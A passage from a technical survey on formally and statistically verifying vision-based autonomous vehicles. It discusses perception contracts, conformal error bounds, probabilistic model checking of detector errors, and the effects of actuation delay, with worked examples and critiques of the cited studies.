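Another approach keeps the image in the proof. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds a map from states to images that a verifier can bound, and describes uncertainty as geometric changes to the image. This avoids a separate limit on v, but the proof covers only the visual effects included in the map.

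### A worst-case error for a fixed controller

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) shows how to use an error limit in a worst-case proof. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a value V, the smallest safety margin on a run from that state under the worst disturbances. If V is positive, the state is safe. The standard calculation assumes the best command at every moment, chosen using the true state, but a real controller can't choose this way because it has only the perceived state.

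Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the controller π. The motion becomes f(x, π(x + e), d), where e is the error in the perceived state and d is the disturbance. Only e and d can then vary, and the calculation uses the worst values of both within their limits.

For a simple controller, the calculation can be exact, and an unsafe result comes with the sequence of errors that causes the failure. For a neural network controller, a verification tool first bounds the commands the network could give for any perceived state within the error limit. The calculation then allows every command in that range. The result is sound, but the range may include commands the network would never give, so a safe system can fail the check.

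Lin and colleagues point out that the form x + e covers any perception module if the limit on e is wide enough. The analyst still has to determine how wide that is. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues object that an earlier study of this kind chose its limit by hand, which makes a formal safety guarantee impossible. The mathematics is still correct, but it only proves that the vehicle is safe if the errors stay within the limit, so the analyst needs separate evidence that they do.

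### Perception contracts

A perception contract makes this division explicit. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that assigns a set of allowed readings to each true state. It has to meet two conditions over a stated range of states and environments:

1. Conformance: in every such state and environment, the actual reading lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: the vehicle meets its safety requirement whichever reading from M(x) the controller receives at each step.

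If the range of states also includes every state the real vehicle can reach, the two conditions imply that the vehicle is safe. At each step, conformance guarantees that the reading is in M(x), so the correctness proof already covers the next state. The analyst has to know roughly where the vehicle can go before proving where it goes, but this isn't circular, because a very crude range is enough and the proof can then establish a much tighter one.

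Allowing larger errors in a contract makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder to prove. A contract that allows every possible reading always conforms, but it can't be used to prove correctness. For the lane-keeping car with a disturbance of at most 0.05 m, the correctness proof fails if the contract allows errors above 0.6 m.

#### Building a contract from data

Li and colleagues learn M from samples. They draw random states and environments, render the images and run the real perception software on them. One regression fits the typical reading for each state, and a second fits a radius around it large enough to contain a chosen share of the readings.

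Conformance is then a percentage. To keep the true share within ε of the measured share with confidence 1 − δ, they take

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this comes to about 34,500. Like DryVR's sample formula, this one is too optimistic, because the same samples also shape the contract. A test on fresh samples would repair this.

The DaRePC algorithm then searches for conditions under which the contract proves safety. It computes the reachable sets with Verse, the Python tool for multi-vehicle scenarios. If a reachable set lies partly outside the required region, the algorithm splits the initial set, drops the environments with the largest perception errors and learns a new contract. If a reachable set lies completely outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

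#### Landing an aircraft

In the first case study, a simulated aircraft with six state variables approaches a runway from 2.3 km away and 120 m up. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the landing. Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

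After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a set of lighting conditions for which the contract proved a safe landing. It had removed much of the range with very dim or very bright ambient light. More surprisingly, it had removed a patch of nearly normal ambient light with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, or about 14 to 23 degrees. Glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. When the ambient light was dimmer at the same sun angle, the sun made up for it and perception worked reliably.

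Removed conditions are not necessarily unsafe, but the aircraft violated the requirement in eight of ten random simulations under them. For a second, larger initial set, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it violated the requirement.

#### Flying a drone through gates

In the second study, which has twelve state variables, a drone flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulation of a laboratory with varying fog and light. Its perception software is a particle filter, which keeps many estimates of the drone's position and gives more weight to those that match the latest image.

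The algorithm needed 23 rounds and proved safety only for a region around clear, bright conditions. All 20 random simulations inside that region stayed in the computed reachable sets, while 19 of 20 outside it violated the requirement.

A particle filter's error also depends on earlier images, so its estimate at a given state can vary with the path taken to reach that state. A contract that depends only on the current state and environment does not account for this. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting their samples along the planned path.

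#### What the tests leave open

The safety proof requires every reading to conform to the contract, but the target conformance rate was only 90% for the landing contract and 70% for the drone contract. In 30 random landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 readings conformed, leaving an average of about 14 per landing that did not. All 30 landings were still safe, though one left the computed reachable sets.

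One plausible explanation is that the reachable sets allow for the worst reading at every step, so a few larger errors do little harm if most others are small. The theorem doesn't establish this. The remaining evidence is 30 successful simulations, which at 95% confidence are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

Conformance also depends on how the analyst draws the samples. A contract can conform for 99% of sampled states and still fail in the region where the vehicle spends most of its time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is meaningful only if operating conditions follow the same distribution as the samples. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a separate step to validate the verified model in the environment where the system will operate.

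### From the reading back to the true state

A proof completed before deployment can cover each possible true state separately, but on the road the vehicle has only the reading and must compute which states could have produced it. If the lane-keeping car's perception error is at most 0.5 m and its measured offset is 0.3 m, the true offset is between −0.2 m and 0.8 m.

An inverse perception contract gives such a set for each reading. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) train a neural network to produce an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. They use NeuReach's loss function, which penalises both misses and large ellipsoids. The theoretical error bound is also the same as NeuReach's, and it is no more informative here because the network has more than 8,000 weights and was trained on only 5,000 samples.

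In a test of the method, a real quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors within a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm around the pad's position. If the ellipsoid was small enough to fit in the box, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it flew to a new position and measured again. It landed safely in all ten runs, whereas a version that accepted every reading failed in nine.

Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when the perception system changes. Most of its error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. With the camera buffer set to one image, as in training, the true position was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. This rose to 2.05% with a buffer of three images and 11.05% with five. A software update that changes the delay could therefore invalidate the contract without any change to the neural network.

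The 0.19% miss rate is an average over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only after a measurement with a small ellipsoid. If one measurement in ten had an ellipsoid small enough for landing, and all the misses were among these, the miss rate at landing would be 1.9%. An analyst should therefore test the measurements that trigger a landing separately.

#### Acting on the riskiest possible state

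*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses an inverse contract to correct a car's perception while it drives. From each reading, a neural network with random weights generates a set of possible true states, and the program passes the riskiest one to the controller. For example, if the car ahead could be anywhere from 22 to 35 m away, the controller acts as if it were 22 m away.

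The safety proof assumes that the set always contains the true state. It also assumes that a command that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. The second assumption is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead but doubtful for the position in the lane. A car 1 m left of the centre and a car 0.9 m right of it have to steer in opposite directions. The distance from the lane centre, which Miao and colleagues use as an example of a risk score, therefore violates the second assumption if the possible states lie on both sides of the centre.

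Tests of the correction in CARLA covered 54 scenarios, one for each combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception software, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45 and lengthened the drives by an average of 2.8%.

Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to sets that didn't contain the true state. On test data, the sets contained it 91.2% of the time. Nine of the failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third. A possible reason is that the training data came from runs with a single safe controller, while other controllers take the car into situations where the sets are less reliable. They report only one verdict per scenario, and verdicts in CARLA can change between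 runs, so some of the rescues may not be repeatable.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors are often much larger in some places than in others. Images blur at high speed, and lidar beams reflect badly at certain angles. A single limit has to cover the worst place, which makes the reachable sets too large everywhere else. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the state space into regions and give each its own limit:

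1. Run the complete system many times with its own controller, and record the true states and the readings.
2. Use some of the runs to choose the regions.
3. In each remaining run, find the largest error within each region. These are the scores for that region.
4. Use conformal prediction to turn the scores for region i into a limit η[i], which a new run exceeds there with probability at most α[i].
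5. Compute worst-case reachable sets, with errors of up to η[i] whenever the state is in region i.

The probabilities α[i] add up to the total risk α, so a new run stays within all its error limits with probability at least 1 − α. A run can leave the reachable sets only after exceeding an error limit.

Dividing the risk among regions takes fewer runs than dividing it among time steps. Splitting a total risk of 5% equally among seven regions requires at least 139 runs that visit each region, while splitting it equally among 90 time steps requires at least 1,799 runs.

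#### Choosing the regions

The regions should make the reachable sets small, but computing those sets for every possible division into regions would take too long. Geng, Waite and colleagues instead minimise a simpler quantity, a weighted sum of the error limits. Regions that the system visits often get more weight, and so do early time steps, because an early error has more time to spread.

A genetic algorithm searches for the best way to divide the state space. It starts with 1,000 random sets of straight cuts through the space. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and combines and randomly changes these to make new sets. The accepted risk can also vary between regions. Accepting more risk where errors are large lowers the error limit there a lot, while accepting less where errors are small raises the limit there only slightly.

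As with any conformal bound, the runs that choose the regions can't also set the limits.

#### Why branches multiply

When a reachable set overlaps two regions with different error limits, the verification tool Verisig has to follow each part separately, and each part may split again later. Controllers that switch between distinct commands cause the same problem.

To keep the number of branches manageable, Geng, Waite and colleagues group branches whose sets have nearby midpoints and replace the sets in each group with one set that encloses them all. The proof remains sound because the new set contains all the old ones, but the new set also contains states that no branch could reach.

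For a model racing car, verification with at most 25 branches took 49 hours and proved that the car stays at least 9 cm from the walls. Raising the limit to 100 branches increased the time to 109 hours and the proven distance to 21 cm. Raising it to 500 increased the time to 336 hours but not the distance. The car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the number of branches has reached 50, so later merging doesn't affect that distance.

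#### Mountain Car and the racing car

Geng, Waite and colleagues compared their method with one that sets a separate error limit for each time step and whose guarantee also covers whole runs. Both methods had a 95% target. The first test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The second test was a one-tenth-scale racing car that used lidar to take a corner. Each test used 4,000 runs, half of them to check the limits.

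| Test | Error limits | Total size of the reachable sets | Test runs within the limits | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Mountain Car | 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | By time step, best result | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
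| Racing car | By time step, best result | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, using seven regions made the sets 21% smaller but took more than five times as long to verify. Using two regions gave worse results than any of the time-based settings. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, and the proven distance from the walls was only about 1 cm greater. The main advantage was that more test runs stayed within the limits. Verifying five seconds of driving took 213 hours, which is a serious obstacle to using the method on longer routes.

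The 95% is again only an average over calibrations and starting states.

### Errors in successive frames

At 20 frames per second, the scene changes little between frames, so camera errors often persist from one frame to the next. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software stops tracking the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses one frame in ten and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses 14 given frames is one in 100 trillion. But if low sun blinds the camera for 0.7 seconds, it can cause all 14 misses.

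A contract that specifies only the percentage of readings that conform does not limit how the bad readings cluster. Suppose 99.9% of readings conform and each landing involves 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, only 37% of landings have no bad reading. If the same percentage of bad readings is concentrated in one landing out of every 1,000, then 99.9% of landings have none, but every reading in the remaining landing is bad.

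Waite and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each run one score per region. Conformal prediction then compares only whole runs, so the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. The reachable sets account for every pattern of errors within the limits.

The error limits are valid only if the calibration runs come from the same closed loop as the runs they are applied to. A new controller takes the car to different places at different speeds, so the camera records different images. Even a change that makes the steering smoother can invalidate the limits. Waite and colleagues state this assumption and leave calibration with a different controller to future work. An analyst therefore has to repeat the calibration after every change to the controller, the perception software or the camera's timing.

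The neural network's training data do not have to match in this way. The Mountain Car network was trained on images with different levels of contrast and tested on blurred images. The guarantee still held because the calibration images had the same blur, though the larger errors made the limits wider.

### Using the estimator's own uncertainty

Many vehicles act on the output of an estimator, such as a Kalman filter, which combines several readings with a model of the motion and reports an estimate and its uncertainty. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, include this uncertainty in the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation. They compute the safest command from the estimate and its uncertainty, whereas Lin and colleagues fix the controller.

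The state consists of the quantities that are known exactly, the estimates of the others, and the covariance Σ, which describes the expected size of the estimation errors. The calculation tracks all three over time. It enlarges each obstacle by a safety factor κ times the largest standard deviation of the position error. It also lets an adversary choose each new measurement within κ standard deviations of the estimator's prediction.

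In one example, a car measures its position with a radio beacon that gets less accurate with distance. The enlargement is about 0.3 m near the beacon and 1.2 m far away. The calculation includes how Σ changes, so it can account for the position becoming less certain as the car drives away from the beacon.

Paudel and Borquez used the result as a safety filter, which overrides the normal controller when the value V gets close to zero. The table shows the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision, with κ = 3. In the pursuit game, one vehicle tries to hit another. The ranges cover three levels of initial uncertainty.

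| Safety filter | Pursuit game | Quadrotor and obstacle | Car with beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4–31.4% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 24.3–30.4% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 4.1–7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Estimation-aware | 0.1–2.5% | 0% | 0% |

In the last two tests, the fixed margin was as safe as the estimation-aware filter but more intrusive. For the car with the beacon, the fixed margin overrode the controller in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware filter. In the pursuit game, the estimation-aware filter intervened in at least 91% of runs, partly because the researchers deliberately made the sensor noise very large.

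The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. If V is positive, κ = 3 and the position error is two-dimensional, the probability that the vehicle is outside the obstacle at that moment is at least 98.9%. Paudel and Borquez don't extend this guarantee to whole runs. They also compute V with a neural network, which marked between 4% and 9% of the unsafe set as safe in the cases where they could compare it with a more exact calculation.

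The theorem also assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that Σ describes them correctly. Persistent errors can break the second assumption. Suppose an estimator averages 100 readings of a parked car, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.03 m, and the filter adds a margin of 0.09 m. If a badly mounted camera shifts all 100 readings by the same amount, the average still has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the 0.09 m margin covers less than a third of it.

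## Modelling perception error with probabilities

A limit on the size of perception errors doesn't help if the camera sometimes misses the car ahead. If a contract allows a miss at every step, the worst case is a car that never brakes, so the safety proof fails. An analyst who knows how often misses happen can instead replace the camera and the perception module with a random sensor and compute the probability of a crash.

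### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Developers of image classifiers routinely count mistakes in a confusion matrix. For each true class, such as "pedestrian", this table gives the share of test images that the classifier assigned to each class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn the table into a model of the whole vehicle:

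1. Fix what is really at the roadside, for example a pedestrian.
2. For every state of the car and every class the classifier might report, look up the state to which the controller would take the car next.
3. Give that move the probability of the report, taken from the confusion matrix. If several reports lead to the same next state, add their probabilities.

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A model checker, a program that analyses such models exhaustively, then computes the probability that the car meets its safety requirement. It solves equations instead of sampling runs, so it can compute a probability of one in a billion as easily as one in ten.

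In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells and has to stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is waiting beside cell 57. The classifier, invented for illustration, reports a pedestrian as a pedestrian with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15 and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 cells per step has to slow down at every step to stop in time. A report of a pedestrian or an object slows the car down, but only a report of a pedestrian makes it stop at the last step. The probability of stopping in time is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%, even though the classifier identifies a pedestrian correctly two times out of three.

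A classifier that reports pedestrians more readily makes the car more likely to stop for a real pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when none is there. The Markov chain gives the probability of each outcome, so an analyst can choose the classifier's setting by its effect on the car instead of by classification accuracy.

### Three frames before braking

A classifier's overall accuracy can be misleading because distant objects are harder to recognise. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, therefore count mistakes in a separate confusion matrix for each range of distances. They measured the object detector YOLOv3 on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. At each step, the Markov chain uses the matrix for the car's current distance from the object.

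The following example is invented. A car approaches a stopped vehicle and has three camera frames in which to detect it before braking must begin. At this distance, the detector finds the vehicle in a frame with probability 0.9. The Markov chain has five states: three frames left, two left, one left, "braking" and "too late". From each of the states with frames left, the car moves to "braking" with probability 0.9 and otherwise uses up a frame. If u[n] is the probability of ending in "too late" with n frames left, then

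u[n] = 0.1 × u[n−1], with u[0] = 1

so u[3] = 0.1³ = 0.001.

The confusion matrix has to match the distance at which the vehicle is being detected. If the detector finds 90% of vehicles in the whole dataset but only 70% at the distance where braking must begin, the probability of missing a vehicle there in all three frames is 0.3³ = 0.027, which is 27 times the 0.001 that the whole-dataset rate gives.

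The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Suppose instead that low sun blinds the camera on one approach in ten, and that the detector works perfectly on the others. The detection probability per frame is still 0.9, but the detector misses in all three frames with probability 0.1. The two cases have the same confusion matrix, because the matrix contains only frame counts, not the order of the frames.

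An analyst can add memory to the chain by splitting each state according to whether the detector missed the previous frame. If half of all misses are followed by another miss, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The data must then consist of sequences of frames instead of separate images. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues note in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2025) that many verification methods still treat each frame separately, and they list models of successive observations as future work.

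Mistakes within a single frame can also be related, as when glare hides every pedestrian at once. If three pedestrians are waiting and the detector finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it misses at least one of them 27% of the time but all three only 0.1% of the time. The car stops if the detector finds any of them, so only the 0.1% matters. Badithela and colleagues (2023) therefore also define a matrix that records, for each image, whether the detector reported any pedestrian, which accounts for related mistakes such as those caused by glare. In their car-and-pedestrian example, this matrix and the separation by distance both gave less pessimistic results than an ordinary confusion matrix.

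### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) applies the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

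The distances were divided into five ranges and the headings into three, and TaxiNet's mistakes were then counted on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, TaxiNet was right in 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5%). The model checker PRISM could analyse 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds because the model's size depends on the number of ranges, not on the size of the neural network.

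Their published model is small enough to work through by hand for a few steps. An aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight has a 1.7% chance of turning too far within three steering commands, and a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway. These numbers do not describe the real aircraft, because in the model a single command can swing the heading from straight to one side. But the model still shows which mistakes matter. Almost all of the 1.7% comes from cases where the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right, but TaxiNet places it on the line and pointing left, so the controller steers it further right.

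TaxiNet misjudges the position in this way with probability 0.339 and the heading with probability 0.107. The model multiplies these to get a probability of 0.036 that both errors occur together. If the same bad images cause both errors, the true probability could be as high as 0.107. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that they treated the errors as independent for simplicity, and that a single matrix covering both position and heading would be more precise.

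#### Rejecting doubtful images

A second version of the system checks each image before using it, by comparing activity inside the neural network with patterns that accompanied earlier mistakes. If an image fails, the system takes another one, and after ten failures in a row it gives up control. About 82% of the images passed. TaxiNet's accuracy on these was 76% for heading and 66% for position, compared with 70% and 62% without the check. In the hand calculation, the check reduces the chance of turning too far from 1.7% to 0.8%, and the chance of leaving the taxiway from 0.9% to 0.4%.

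If failures were independent, the probability of ten rejected images in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. But the system takes each image from almost the same place as the last and in the same light, so if one fails, the next probably will too. In the extreme case where all ten images pass or fail together, the probability is 18%.

The perception module may also return a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) builds such sets with conformal prediction and models how likely each set is for each true state. The drawback is that there can be too many possible sets to model easily. TaxiNet's 15 combinations of position and heading, for example, would allow 32,768 sets.

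### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A probability estimated from a finite number of images may be wrong. Suppose the detection probability of 0.9 in the braking example comes from 90 detections in 100 independent frames. The 95% confidence interval for the miss probability is then 4.9% to 17.6%. The corresponding interval for the probability of three independent misses is 0.0001 to 0.0055, so the true value could be more than five times the original estimate of 0.001. With 10,000 frames and the same detection rate, the upper end falls to about 0.0012.

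Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to carry this uncertainty through the whole aircraft model. FACT first writes the probability of an unsafe event as a formula in the unknown transition probabilities, then finds its highest and lowest values consistent with the image counts. The formula grows so quickly that FACT could not analyse models with more than three steering commands within a two-hour limit.

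To get that far, they had to leave out every mistake that never occurred in the images. For example, TaxiNet never reported a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. In the one case where they could compare results with and without the unseen mistakes, including them made little difference. This is less reassuring for longer runs, where a rare mistake has more opportunities to occur.

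An interval Markov decision process avoids the large formula because the model checker only has to pick the worst probabilities in the ranges at each step. The model can also contain choices without probabilities. For example, if a car's exact position within a cell is unknown, the model lists every cell the car could reach next, and the model checker again picks the worst one.

### Conservative perception models

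Ranges based only on image counts still have a gap, because the detection probability changes with distance even within a single cell. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, set out to close it. They call a model conservative if the lowest safety probability computed from it is no higher than the safety probability of the real system. An analyst can then be wrong only by being too pessimistic. They construct the perception part of the model in three steps:

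1. Divide the states into bins, for example by distance to the obstacle.
2. In each bin, count the detections and compute a confidence interval for the average detection probability. For an overall error risk of α with n bins, each interval gets an error risk of α/n.
3. Fit one smooth curve, a logistic regression, to all the data. Find how much it rises or falls within each bin, and widen the bin's interval by that amount at both ends.

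Their synthetic test shows why the third step matters. It uses an artificial detector whose detection probability falls smoothly with distance and is 50% at 35 metres. In the bin from 30 to 40 metres, the probability drops from 62% to 38% and averages 50%. With plenty of data, the confidence interval shrinks to almost exactly 50%, which is wrong at nearly every distance in the bin. The third step widens the interval to between 26% and 74%, which covers the true range but is about twice as wide as necessary. A bin one metre wide would need widening by only about 2.5 percentage points at each end, but would contain a tenth of the data.

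#### What the theorem guarantees

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the data, the true safety probability lies between the lowest and highest values from the model checker. The result also requires a conservative model of the car's motion and controller, which standard methods can provide.

The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. The paper reports that this largely held in its case studies and leaves a theoretical investigation to future work. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall with distance, so it would miss the drop in performance of a detector that works well at 15 and 25 metres but badly at 20.

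The model also draws a new detection result at every step, with a probability that depends only on the current state. If low sun blinds the camera for a whole approach, the theorem does not apply, however wide the intervals are. In the braking example, a conservative interval around 0.9 would give a miss probability near 0.001 when the true probability was 0.1.

#### Braking in CARLA

The main test used CARLA and a more recent detector, YOLO11. A car had to brake for a stationary red Toyota Prius and stay more than 5 metres away from it. The controller braked only while YOLO11 detected the obstacle, so every missed frame reduced the braking.

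To build the model, Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 detection results on 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 runs, so the true crash probability was between 62% and 70%, at 95% confidence. The comparison below shows whether each method's range for the safety probability contained the true value.

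| Perception model | Result in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Detection rates without confidence intervals | Wrong for every bin width |
| Confidence intervals, not widened | Right only for narrow bins |
| Logistic curve with its own confidence interval | Wrong for narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals, widened | Right for every bin width |

The test supports the method but is not very demanding. With wide bins, the ranges were so broad that they could easily contain a crash probability of about two thirds. An analyst of a real braking system would need a useful bound on a far smaller probability. The logistic curve also failed when used alone, which shows that it did not fit YOLO11 closely, yet the theorem relies on the same curve for the widening.

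The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because they are calculated as if all the results were independent. Each approach supplied about 360 results, roughly 0.6 metres apart, so a 5-metre bin contains eight or nine results from the same approach. If those results always agreed, the correct interval would be about three times as wide.

### Error models inside a simulator

A simulator can use a much more detailed random sensor model than a model checker can, because a model checker needs a small model. A perception error model takes the true positions of nearby road users from the simulator and returns what the perception module might have output. It can shift a car by half a metre, lose it for several frames or add one that isn't there. The simulator doesn't have to render images, so runs take much less computation.

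Engineers fit such a model to recorded drives for which they know the true positions of objects, for example from human labels. Suppose that at one distance the detector misses an object in 100 of 1,000 frames, and that 50 of these misses directly follow another miss. In the model, the probability of a miss is then 50/100 = 0.5 after another miss and 50/900, or about 0.06, after a detection. The model reproduces the probability of three misses in a row, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which engineers could not estimate from separate images.

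The resulting simulator is deliberately stochastic, so an analyst can use it with held-out tests and conformal prediction. But the guarantee covers only runs with errors drawn from the fitted model. Recorded drives contain few near-collisions, so the model is fitted to the least data in the states that matter most for safety.

#### Generating the images

An error model leaves out the image, so it can't show how a controller that works directly on pixels would react. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) addressed this for the taxiing aircraft with a generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. As Mitra and colleagues describe, the first network replaces the camera, so a verifier handles only a few inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

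The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and it assigns no probabilities to them. Katz and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the range of plausible images the generator captures. Even if the generator could reproduce 95% of real frames, a camera taking 20 frames per second would record, on average, one image per second that the proof does not cover.

Verifying one step at a time also makes the reachable set slightly wider than necessary at each step. To reduce this, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) join several steps of the motion and the image generator into one large network and verify them together. Another later method uses a simplified version of the controller so that it can analyse the system in continuous time.

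In 2023, Waite and colleagues instead began with a clean model of what the sensor should record and learned only the noise from real data, an approach Mitra and colleagues also describe. For mild noise such as blur, they trained a generator. For more disruptive noise, such as lidar beams that reflect off a surface and never return, they trained a classifier to predict which readings would be affected. They then verified the clean model and the noise together, for Mountain Car and a small racing car. The guarantee applies to real sensors only if the learned noise matches the sensors' actual noise. Waite and colleagues planned to add a PAC bound on the mismatch, which would let an analyst test this assumption.

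More realistic images do not remove the need for such a test. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* points out that neural reconstructions of real scenes look photorealistic, but nobody has yet shown when they are sound enough for verification.

### Testing the model in a new environment

The validation step in the same paper checks whether an interval model still applies when the environment changes. The analyst first builds and verifies the model with data from the original environment, then records perception results in the new environment. For each cell of the state space, these results give a probability distribution over the possible error rates. The confidence that the model is still valid in that cell is the share of this distribution that lies inside the model's ranges.

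In one test, a simulated agent had to come within 2 units of a target whose position it perceived with random errors. The interval model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. In four sets of 1,000 runs in the original environment, every run succeeded, and the typical confidence across cells was 65% to 78%. The researchers then shifted the perceived target by 2.45 to 3 units. Success fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence dropped to zero in all ten cases. These shifts were easy to detect because each was larger than the target's radius. The researchers left out smaller shifts, for which they could not clearly say whether the model still applied.

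The reported confidence is the median over all cells, so up to half of them may have a lower value. The paper's theorem requires every cell in the model to be valid at once. If ten independent cells each had a confidence of 78%, the probability that all ten were valid would be only 8%, and this model had 576 cells. An analyst can therefore use the median as a warning that perception has changed, but not as the confidence in the safety guarantee. The paper also considers taking the lowest value, but this would often give a confidence near zero simply because some cells contain very little data.

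The method was also tested on Mountain Car with noisy images. The model had 1,008 cells and about 23,000 transitions, and it guaranteed a 99.9% chance of reaching the top from certain starting states. In one of these states, the car was already at top speed and about four steps from the goal. Harder starting states would need smaller cells, which would require a larger model and more images.

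## Vehicle-model error and the step to the real vehicle

In the lane-keeping car's simulator, every steering command takes effect at once, but real actuators take time to respond. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) found a delay of 0.14 seconds before the hydraulic unit on a test bench for car brakes responded to a command. A simulator that leaves out such a delay has a vehicle-model error, which means that the simulated and the real vehicle move differently under the same inputs, and better perception does not remove this error.

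If corrections reach the lane-keeping car's wheels m steps late, its equation becomes

e[k+1] = e[k] − 0.2 (e[k−m] + v[k−m]) + d[k]

The original car has m = 0. The table shows what happens with the same noise and a longer delay.

| Delay | Standard deviation of the offset | Steps outside the lane | Driving time per such step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 m | 1 in 3 million | 41 hours |
| 0.05 s | 0.185 m | 1 in 240,000 | 3.3 hours |
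| 0.10 s | 0.206 m | 1 in 27,000 | 23 minutes |
| 0.15 s | 0.233 m | 1 in 3,900 | 3 minutes |

With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the loop is unstable, and the car swings more and more widely even without noise. The proof that the noise-free car stays in its lane holds only for a car with no delay.

### Varying, fixed and missing quantities

Uncertainty about the vehicle also comes from both random variation and lack of knowledge. The weight of the passengers changes from run to run, so a simulator can treat it as noise, but the steering delay of a particular model of car has one value that nobody knows exactly. The equations can also leave out physics such as tyre slip, in which case no choice of mass or delay will make the simulated car skid.

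Averaging over a fixed but unknown value can hide an unsafe vehicle. Suppose a requirement allows one step in 10,000 outside the lane, and engineers consider the four delays in the table equally likely. If the simulator draws a new delay for each run, the average is one step in 13,000, so the car passes. More runs would only estimate that average more precisely. But every car of this model has the same delay on every drive. If that delay is 0.15 seconds, the cars are outside their lanes 2.6 times as often as the requirement allows.

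The remedy is to compute the failure rate separately for each possible value and report the highest. The values have to be close together, because the rate rises sevenfold between 0.10 and 0.15 seconds.

Whether a quantity counts as fixed depends on the claim. Brake wear is fixed for one car on one day but varies across a fleet. For a claim about the fleet, 10,000 runs of one car sample brake wear only once. The usual 59 runs without a failure must then come from 59 different cars.

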